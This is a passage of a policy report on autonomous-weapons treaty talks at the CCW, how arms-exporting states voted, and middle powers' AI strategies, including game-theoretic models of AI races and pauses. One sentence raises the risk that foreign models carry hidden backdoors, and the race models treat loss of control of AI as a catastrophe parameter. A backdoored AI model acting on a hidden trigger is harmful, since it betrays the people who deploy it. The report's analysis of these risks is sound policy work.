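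Building expertise alone costs much less than supporting a national developer. Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year, less than 1 percent of what South Korea's frontier project may cost. Mistral may be worth supporting for other reasons, such as providing a second source of models, although Macron still had to ask Washington for access to American models in June 2026.

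## Arms-exporting states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Any one government can block a decision in the main UN talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 members of the talks met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. About 100 of them wanted binding rules, but the conference ended without promising any. The talks offer a way to test whether a large arms industry makes a government resist limits on weapons.

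### The convention and its consensus rule

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention itself contains few rules. Members add protocols, each on one type of weapon. There are five so far, including a ban on blinding lasers, and the newest dates from 2003. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts.

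The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, whether on procedure or substance. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that two CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants ended in mid-November, days before the main conference, without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers, above all the EU, to speak only at the end of the day, and wanted any member to be able to stop them by complaining.

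A serious argument for consensus is that a rule accepted by Russia, the United States, India and Israel would restrain states that build these weapons. In *Strained missions*, Bhila (2024) adds that consensus talks force governments to work through the technical questions, which makes the resulting law more effective. But this is hard work for small delegations, and 63 states of the Global South do not belong to the convention. Bhila also finds that most states want new law, while highly militarised ones want to interpret existing law and agree non-binding principles.

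### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In 2023 CCW members told the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments could work on a text for three years without saying whether it would become a treaty. The group's Dutch chair revised the draft after each round. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

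On 5 September 2026 all 128 members accepted the group's report, which included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). American and Russian delegates had first removed or weakened several widely supported provisions, but the report still gave treaty supporters an agreed text to build on. The next month Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee in Geneva, proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028.

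On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

The figure of 163 overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" may be non-binding. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service JURIST. That is still about three-quarters of the CCW's members.

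Russia again blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to the wording after that.

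| Proposal | What the expert group would do | What it would produce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly spelling out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, final text | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument whose legal status remains open |

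The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty, though the change of verb drew most of the attention. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The other changes were worse for treaty supporters, because the final text no longer includes a commitment to a protocol or any mention of prohibitions.

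The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* pointed out that a protocol "remains a possibility" and that the mandate is short. An end date has some value after twelve years of talks, but the group's result will again need every state's consent, so a state that opposes binding rules lost almost nothing by agreeing.

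### Who did the blocking

Løvold blames Russia first and the United States second. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" until the word was removed at about 3:30 on the last morning, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States wanted voluntary norms. Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, but JURIST also names both countries as opponents, and the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post adds Israel.

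Russia argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. Russia is using such weapons in Ukraine, and neither argument has much to do with export sales.

Britain, France and Germany are all large arms exporters, and France is among the largest in the world. All three backed talks, though without insisting on a binding outcome, so a big arms industry does not by itself make a government obstruct talks. Voters in these countries may want a binding treaty. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one, 94 percent of British respondents were in favour, and support in France and Germany was similarly strong.

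### How ten arms exporters voted

The General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 2024 and 2025, before the committee vote of October 2026. Human Rights Watch lists the states that voted no or abstained in 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and in 2024. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists them for 2025. A state on none of these lists either voted yes or was absent.

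| State | Arms exports | No votes and abstentions | Position in the talks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel | $19.2 billion of contracts in 2025 | Abstained 2023 and 2024; no in 2025 and 2026 | Existing law is enough, and autonomy can make attacks more precise |
| Turkey | $10 billion in 2025 | Abstained 2023, 2024 and 2025 | A ban is premature without an agreed definition |
| South Korea | About $10 billion of tanks for Poland alone | None | Talks should not hamper civilian robotics research |
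| Sweden | More than half of Saab's sales | None | Ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest |
| UAE | About half of EDGE's $25 billion order book | Abstained 2023 | Voted for the 2024 resolution |
| India | About $2.8 billion in 2024–25 | No in 2023; abstained 2024 | The CCW is the right forum, and a treaty is premature |
| Poland | Loitering munitions and portable missiles | Abstained 2024 and 2025 | Backed an American-led draft based on existing law |
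| Ukraine | Small, because of wartime restrictions | Abstained 2024 | Supports voluntary principles on military AI |
| Pakistan | Fighter jets made with China | None | First state to call for a ban, in 2013 |
| Brazil | Transport and light attack aircraft | None | Wants a binding protocol |

None of these states mentions arms sales in explaining its position, but a government would be unlikely to volunteer that reason. South Korea came closest to making an industrial argument, in 2015, but that argument concerned civilian robots.

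A vote in favour also commits a government to very little. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows that the United States voted yes in 2024, as did South Korea, Sweden and the UAE. Yet Human Rights Watch reports that the United States vigorously opposed using that resolution to start treaty negotiations. South Korea's record therefore shows that it is willing to talk, but not necessarily that it would give up any arms sales. Sponsoring a resolution is a stronger signal. Of the ten states, only Brazil is among the 2025 sponsors named in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

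### Separating exports from other motives

Export earnings alone don't explain these positions. Among the biggest exporters in the table, Israel and Turkey are the most hostile to new rules, while South Korea and Sweden are less so. The kinds of weapons each country sells explain somewhat more. New rules might restrict Israel's radar-hunting Harpy and Turkey's swarming Kargu, but they would not affect the crewed aircraft that Sweden and Brazil mainly sell. The UAE is the exception, because EDGE had already unveiled a swarming drone when the country stopped abstaining.

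Brazil has taken a different position on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The Brazilian company Avibras made them, and Brazil has stayed out of the 2008 treaty that bans them. Brazil also objected that other governments had negotiated the treaty outside the CCW, so industry may not have been its only reason. But the contrast suggests that a government finds it much easier to champion limits on weapons that its own companies don't sell.

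Military threat explains some of the votes, though it can lead a government to support or oppose a treaty. India and Pakistan each see the other as a likely enemy. India, which has the larger arms industry and more engineers, called a treaty premature, while Pakistan has been asking for one for 13 years. The weaker side in a rivalry has more to gain from a rule that binds both. In 2024 Poland, Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states all abstained, apparently because they fear Russia. But Finland did not, although it has the longest border with Russia of any EU member.

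By December 2025 only Poland in that group was still abstaining. The Russian threat remained, but the resolution had changed. The 2024 text set up consultations in New York, outside the CCW, while the 2025 text created no new meetings and urged the CCW to finish its own work. Eight of the 15 states that had abstained in 2024, including India and Ukraine, neither abstained nor voted no on the new text. Some may have been absent, but the shift fits India's stated reason for its earlier votes, which was that the matter belonged in the CCW. Dislike of a rival forum probably mattered more to these states than the arms trade did.

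Of the ten states, Turkey cast the votes that best fit an export motive, though no document proves that motive. It abstained on both texts. One of the threats that had driven its drone programme was receding, since the PKK announced in May 2025 that it would disband, but Turkey has other enemies. Its stated objection has also been weaker since September 2026, when it accepted the expert report's definition along with everyone else.

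The US switch from yes in 2024 to no in 2025 was a test of alliance loyalty. South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine did not follow, and Poland kept abstaining. Israel moved from abstention to no in the same vote. That could reflect two years of war, but Israel also often votes with Washington on disarmament, even when its weapons makers have little at stake. For example, the two countries cast the only votes against a 2025 resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. Israel's growing arms exports may also explain its opposition, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the war or its alignment with Washington.

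The exporters' actions in Geneva are harder to judge because the decisive meeting was closed. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2024 that India and Israel, along with Russia and the United States, had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty proposals. In 2026, a reluctant Indian or Turkish delegate could keep quiet, knowing that Russia would object. Accounts of the last night therefore show which states were willing to take the blame, but perhaps not all those that were pleased with the result.

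### The military AI summits

Governments that do not want binding rules often say they prefer voluntary ones. The Netherlands and South Korea gave them a chance to support voluntary rules through a series of summits on responsible military AI, which cover uses from logistics to targeting.

| Summit | States that endorsed the final document | Notable absences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel attended but did not endorse it |
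| Seoul, September 2024 | 61, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 that attended | The United States and China |

The A Coruña document sets out 20 principles. It says states should keep humans responsible for AI-enabled weapons, maintain a clear chain of command, test their systems, and share information about national oversight where security allows. South Korea, Ukraine, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed it. It does not stop a country from building or selling any weapon.

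Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to be held back while their rivals carry on. The same fear of falling behind arose here even though states face no penalty for breaking the principles. Some states may have declined to sign mainly because the United States did, or because they had little time to study the text. Even so, the drop from 61 signatories to 35 makes it hard to present the summits as a dependable substitute for law.

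More than 50 states, including Israel and Turkey, have endorsed a separate American declaration on military AI from 2023. Its guidelines are general, and each government decides how to apply them.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Turkey and Poland neither opposed it nor abstained, but on the same day they abstained on a resolution about autonomous weapons that looked ahead to negotiations on an instrument. So they accept discussion of military AI at the UN but object to steps that could lead to rules for a particular weapon. The United States objects to the discussion as well. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted for a similar text in 2024 but against the 2025 resolution on military AI, warning that it could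 lead towards global governance of the subject.

### A treaty without the objectors

Before the November conference failed, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and other governments to prepare a "parallel process" outside the CCW. Løvold now sees such a process as the only way forward. The idea has two precedents, both of which followed a failure in the CCW.

In May 1996 CCW members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban themselves, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, after a CCW review conference had refused to start negotiations, and 107 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Neither process gave any state a veto, and each took less than two years.

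Russia, the United States, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. Members of the mine treaty have nonetheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once made mines have stopped. The cluster munition treaty also had influence in South Korea, where Hanwha split off its cluster munition business after European funds had excluded the company.

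But of the states in the table, only Sweden belongs to the cluster munition treaty. Poland joined the mine treaty but left in February 2026, shortly after Finland and the three Baltic states. All five cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine has declared its obligations under the mine treaty suspended. Such treaties seem to hold well until a member expects to need the weapon, and then to do little to restrain it, because members can withdraw with six months' notice in peacetime.

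Autonomous weapons would also be harder to give up than mines. By the 1990s many armies saw mines as cheap, old and replaceable, but many now see autonomy as the future of warfare, partly because a drone that picks its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. A ban would be harder to verify too, because a software setting may be all that separates a legal drone from a forbidden one, while inspectors can count mines in a warehouse. Some supporters of a ban would hesitate to sign a treaty that their rivals reject. Pakistan, for example, stayed out of both earlier treaties and would probably not accept limits that did not bind India.

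The General Assembly offers another route. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for approving arms exports. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. Every UN member can take part there, including the 63 states that Bhila counts as outside the CCW. But the Assembly cannot make states join a treaty. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was also negotiated there, had 74 parties by October 2025, none of them a nuclear power.

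A treaty could hurt arms exporters by taking away customers, even if the main producing states didn't join. The mine and cluster munition treaties forbid members to acquire the weapons as well as to use them. According to Løvold, 130 countries have signalled support for a treaty on autonomous weapons. If most of them joined one that banned weapons like the Kargu, Turkey would lose a large part of its potential market even if it didn't sign. American and Russian producers would suffer less because they have large orders at home. Dependence on exports gives a government a reason to resist such a treaty, but it would also make the country's arms industry more vulnerable once the treaty existed.

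## Proposals: build, buy access, build jointly or agree limits

Few analysts who advise middle powers on AI think any of these countries could reach the frontier alone. The analysts disagree about what the countries should do instead. Some want each country to build a weaker model as a backup. Others propose buying access to American models, spending the money on using AI, sharing the cost of a frontier model among allies, or persuading those leading in AI to stop before their systems become too dangerous.

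### A national model as a fallback

*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the strongest case for building. Its author worked on the British government taskforce that decided a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money, but now worries that such advice repeats a famous mistake. In 1969 the World Bank told South Korea to make machinery instead of steel, because the country had no iron ore and nearby Japan had the world's most efficient steelmaker. South Korea built the POSCO steelworks anyway, and by 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world.

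The essay argues that a slightly worse AI model will do for many tasks, but that a country needs something close to the best for national security and in markets where a small lead wins most of the customers. American companies have the best models, but they increasingly vet their users, and the US government has started to use access as a diplomatic tool. The essay cites reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Claude Mythos. Open-weight models are an alternative, but developers can stop releasing them. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly because it had triggered internal safety thresholds. Chinese models carry a further risk, because a defence ministry cannot rule out a hidden backdoor. The essay therefore favours a state-backed laboratory that maintains an "always-on fallback" while the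 country goes on buying American models. A decent fallback would also help the country bargain over price.

If small differences in capability matter so much in national security, a national fallback model that is months behind will not meet the need either. It is useful only where it beats the open-weight models that anyone can download for free. Suppose a year-long cut-off would cost an economy $100 billion, free models would avoid half of that loss, and a national model would avoid another $10 billion. If the chance of such a cut-off is 5 percent a year, the national model is worth $500 million a year as insurance. On these assumptions, South Korea's frontier project, at about $12 billion, would take 24 years to pay for itself, so it needs other benefits to justify it.

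The comparison with steel is also weaker than it looks. Japanese steelmakers trained POSCO's engineers, and Japan paid for part of the plant as compensation for its colonial rule. No American AI company is offering to teach a foreign rival. A steelworks also lasts for decades, far longer than an AI model. And other steel projects failed, such as Nigeria's Ajaokuta steelworks, which has never reached full production after more than 40 years.

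Leicht makes a more political objection in *Import Imperatives*. A national champion behind the frontier "fails extraordinarily slowly". A minister who has spent a few hundred million on it hears that things are going well and waits another year before trying anything else. Meanwhile, the government protects its investment by steering ministries and companies towards an inferior product. Leicht's example is French civil servants who spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log in to the approved video software, then give up and phone instead.

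A government could avoid the second problem by never requiring anyone to use the national model. Leicht would also keep a fallback, since he suggests that European allies could share one, perhaps Mistral. So the two sides mostly disagree about how many fallbacks there should be. Sharing one model among ten allies is far cheaper than building ten, and each ally can still hold its own copy.

### Buying access with supply-chain leverage

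Leicht mainly proposes importing frontier AI under long-term agreements that governments negotiate with the developers. He sorts the risks to an importer by severity, because a remedy for one may be useless or far too expensive for another.

| Risk | Leicht's comparison | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rising prices and worse service | A predatory software company | Contracts and data centres that make it easy to change supplier |
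| A supplier gives scarce computing power to others | The oil cartel OPEC | Several providers in different countries, and some computing power at home |
| A complete cut-off | Russia | Secure data centres for defence work, and a weaker model in a friendly country |

Unlike oil, computing power cannot be stockpiled for later use. A contract helps with the first two risks but much less with the third, because an American developer has to obey a US export order whatever it has promised its customers. To reduce the third risk, a middle power needs a commitment from the US government and something to offer in return.

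Some countries already supply technology that AI depends on. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need. Chatham House recommends that states concentrate their resources on becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues consider the leverage this brings valuable in almost every future they can foresee.

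Using this leverage is harder. *Against Comparative Advantage* objects that the threat works only if the country could endure American retaliation, including in other fields. The Netherlands relies on the United States for its fighter aircraft and much of its defence, and ASML's machines contain American components. In June 2026 the Dutch lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else. Nobody had made a threat, so the episode is not a fair test of one, but it suggests that leverage offers little protection against an order that officials write in a hurry without thinking about allies.

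The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, thinks this approach leads to deeper capture. She mocks proposals that Europe should win access by offering American cloud companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks, and regards Leicht's latest ideas as the same kind of proposal. The UAE's experience supports both Leicht and Caffarra. It got its chips, as Leicht would predict, but on terms that left it more dependent on Washington.

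The best reply to Caffarra is that some kinds of leverage last longer than others. A government that subsidises an American data centre has given most of its help by the time the building is finished. ASML's customers need spare parts and new machines every year, so the Dutch government still has something to withhold.

### Deploying other people's models

Leicht and Ball want middle powers to lead in using frontier AI rather than making it. They compare AI to electricity, which every rich country has in abundance. The comparison supports access over ownership, since many rich countries import their fuel.

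This proposal is attractive because its benefits do not depend on who wins the race. Hospitals that have reorganised their records and trained their staff can use the next good model from any supplier. Middle powers also have relevant assets. According to Caffarra, Leicht now concedes that Europe has what industrial AI needs, including factory data and deep industrial expertise. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* adds that countries without frontier developers still strongly influence how AI affects people's lives.

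The obvious objection is that heavy users lose the most if a supplier cuts off access. Leicht's answer is to keep the software around the model independent of the model's supplier, so that users can switch models. This is fairly cheap if they plan for it from the start. A tax office, for example, could keep its data, instructions and test cases separate from the model, and spend one day every few months running on an open-weight substitute. These trials would also show which jobs need a frontier model, and there might be very few of them.

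But a substitute cannot solve the problem for tasks where the frontier model is much better, such as searching software for security flaws. A government that relies entirely on deployment has to accept that weakness or combine deployment with another proposal.

### Joint projects and who has paid for them

Brookings argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China on their own but can preserve some choice by acting together, for instance by opening their public procurement to one another. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier cyber crises.

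The most ambitious plan is a shared frontier model. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that this would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, or roughly 0.6 percent a year of the combined output of the G7 countries other than the United States. He also writes in *Import Imperatives* that everywhere outside the United States and China is already outmatched in capital, energy, chips and talent. The two positions are compatible only if the allies pool their money on this scale, and so far they have pooled far less.

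| Joint project | Money | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany | €500 million, half from European funds and half from Germany | Running since 2025 |
| OpenEuroLLM, open-weight models for European languages | €37 million, more than half from the EU | Began in 2025 |
| EU "gigafactories", up to seven large computing centres | About €30 billion, if private investors contribute | Planned |
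| Allied frontier model | $500 billion | A proposal |

JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, more than twice as many as South Korea's frontier project plans to buy, but climate scientists and physicists also use it. Canada's largest contribution to a developer was a national subsidy of up to 240 million Canadian dollars for Cohere in 2024. Cohere's commercial acquisition of Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026 created the closest thing to a shared Canadian and European developer.

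In support of building jointly, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, and argues that a partnership would give its members more weight in AI governance. CERN is the less useful comparison because its members share discoveries that none of them could sell. Airbus is a commercial success, but it took more than 30 years from its founding in 1970 to deliver more airliners than Boeing, a pace that would make an AI project pointless.

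Partners in a joint AI project could each demand a data centre, although a large training run is easiest in one place. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter together, and each insisted on its own final assembly line. Control is also difficult to share, because giving every member a copy of the weights means none can cut off the others, but also gives thieves more places to break into.

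*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes a compromise in which countries would start with national laboratories, because coordination is easier and they can postpone arguments about sharing the benefits. The laboratories would make informal agreements to work together and might merge later. Work would start sooner, but each government would then have a national champion to defend, which would make a merger harder.

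### Carnegie's four scenarios

How the technology develops partly determines which of these proposals makes sense. Winter-Levy and colleagues build four scenarios based on two variables: how fast the frontier advances and the "frontier premium" of the best models over cheap ones. The proposals in the last column follow from the scenarios.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Proposal it favours |
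| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Deployment, with whichever model is cheapest |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rapid deployment, with software that can change models easily |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Buying access, or a joint model, which has time to catch up |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Supply-chain leverage, and limits on the most dangerous systems |

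In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy. Developers have learned to prevent distillation, and American export controls keep the best chips scarce. Winter-Levy and colleagues see the June 2026 restrictions as the beginnings of rationed access. They expect tighter restrictions if models acquire cyber and military abilities well beyond those of Mythos.

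The national fallback is not clearly the best option in any scenario. If the premium is small, free models do the same job, and if it is large, the fallback is too far behind to protect a country from the attacks it fears most. A fallback is most useful when the premium is moderate, for example if Chinese developers stop publishing their model weights but their methods remain easy to copy.

A country may also face two scenarios at once. Progress is fast, and open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. A translation office therefore faces something like Transform or Die, while a cyber defence agency is closer to Chokepoint World. The two should probably follow different strategies, because a single national plan would serve one of them badly.

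### The race in *Racing to the Precipice*

A joint frontier project would spend $125 billion a year, nearly the 2026 average for the five large American companies. That would make it a serious new competitor, and its supporters have to consider whether adding one would make AI more dangerous.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as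 bad for a team as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level s that is best for itself, given what the others do. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which has probability 1/n with n teams, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the risk from its own carelessness matters less to it.

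With µ = 2 and e = 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Both more teams and more information increase the danger here. Information does so because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. However, if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, extra teams can make the outcome safer, because a weak team that takes big risks is less likely to win.

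### An entrant too far behind to win

When every team's capability is public, the only capability gap that matters is the one between the top two teams. The leader can raise its safety level, s, to gap/e, where e is the enmity between teams, before the second team would gain by undercutting it. If the leader has a capability of 1.6, the second team has 1.2, and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If e were 0.5, the leader would choose 0.8 and the chance would fall to 20 percent.

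A third team now enters, with enmity back at 1:

| Capability of the new team | Gap between the best two | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

The entrant with a capability of 0.5 changes nothing, because neither leader needs to worry about it. The other two entrants make the race closer and more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, even a weak entrant can do harm. The same leader would choose a safety level of 0.8 against one rival and 0.53 against two, since either might be strong. But this calculation assumes that the entrant's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 2. In practice, developers publish benchmark results, so everybody can see roughly how capable Mistral's models and the Korean models are.

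So a national fallback probably has little effect on how careful the leading American and Chinese companies are, while a well-funded joint project that nearly caught up could make them less careful. This is a serious argument against the joint project, although its supporters might reply that more cautious governments would run it. In this model, good intentions help only if they reduce enmity or if the cautious team is far enough ahead to take precautions without losing its lead.

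The model also leaves out some dangers from weak entrants, since only the winner can cause a disaster in it. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a catastrophe can start at any developer and ruins them all. In Gan's calibrated cases, if every developer adds its own fixed hazard, total risk rises with the number of developers, even where each slows down a little. A weak entrant also adds risk outside the race if it publishes AI model weights that help criminals.

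Gan's other results are more relevant to competitors at the frontier. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the contrast between the two cases is more informative than the individual figures.

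In Gan's model, one developer slowing down improves safety much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. A middle power that imposed a speed limit on its own company would therefore gain little safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so each developer still gains as much from going faster as before.

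A fallback could slightly reduce the pressure to race. *Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that good sovereign models will erode the American companies' pricing power, and lower expected profits would give those companies less reason to hurry. This effect is probably small as long as the fallback remains well behind their models.

### Limits on the most dangerous systems

Middle powers have an unusually strong interest in limits on frontier AI. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, and even without one they have almost no chance of winning the race. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI improves fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the race could lead to war, since a state may strike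 first if it fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage.

The main objection to agreed limits is that the United States and China would have to accept them, and each fears losing to the other. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If racing is always in a state's own interest, middle powers are wasting their time by seeking an agreement.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues dispute that. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can exceed 1. A racing state has a safety level, s, of 0.85, meaning a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A pausing state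 has no such risk but is slower. The parameter σ represents technological uncertainty.

A state will pause if its rival also pauses when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

and will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. B = (1 − s)/σ is the speed gained by racing, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the results are:

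| Outcome, and the paper's name for it | Two equal states | A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both race (Preemption) | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Each pauses if it expects the other to (Trust) | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| The leader pauses and the follower races (Subversion) | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause (Safe Harmony) | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

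A state that thinks losing control of AI could cause human extinction would almost certainly judge the harm to be more than 1.6 times the value of winning. Two equal rivals that both made this judgment would prefer pausing together to racing each other, but each would have to trust the other to pause. That problem is much easier to solve than a race neither wants to leave, because inspections and early warning can help. Under these assumptions, the objection that racing is always rational fails.

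Some of the model's assumptions are generous. The 15 percent risk is a judgement based on surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent or more. If the risk is 2 percent instead, the cost at which equal states would join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.5. The model also assumes that a pause removes all risk and that one of the states still wins the full prize. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for decades, and nobody knows whether the safety problem can be solved in that time. The model cannot represent cheating on an agreement, and it treats each state as a single rational actor.

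Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, polls and new institutions since 2023. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the paper's contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Middle powers could change some of the numbers in this model, even though they are not players in it. Their safety institutes can publish evidence that raises the superpowers' estimate of C. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would lower W. Countries that both sides trust could host inspectors or track where the most advanced chips go. Building a rival frontier model would probably undermine these efforts, because Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to become less attractive as more players join. Supporters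 of a joint model could answer that it would get its members into the negotiations. In 1979, NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate them away, and eight years later a treaty banned the whole class. But building a model as a bargaining chip is dangerous if the negotiations fail.

Limits are also easier to agree on early. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can pause or race at any moment while safety research gradually catches up. When the companies are equally advanced, they pause if their AI is only moderately ahead of what is safe, but race once it is far ahead, because by then a further advance adds little to a danger that is already high.

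Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* ignorance makes teams safer. The results differ because the models describe different situations. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and have no agreement to enforce, so they mainly use information to decide when to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back because their rivals do, so they need to know whether those rivals have secretly moved ahead. Inspections are therefore essential to a pause, but if the pause collapsed, the information from them could make the race that followed more dangerous.

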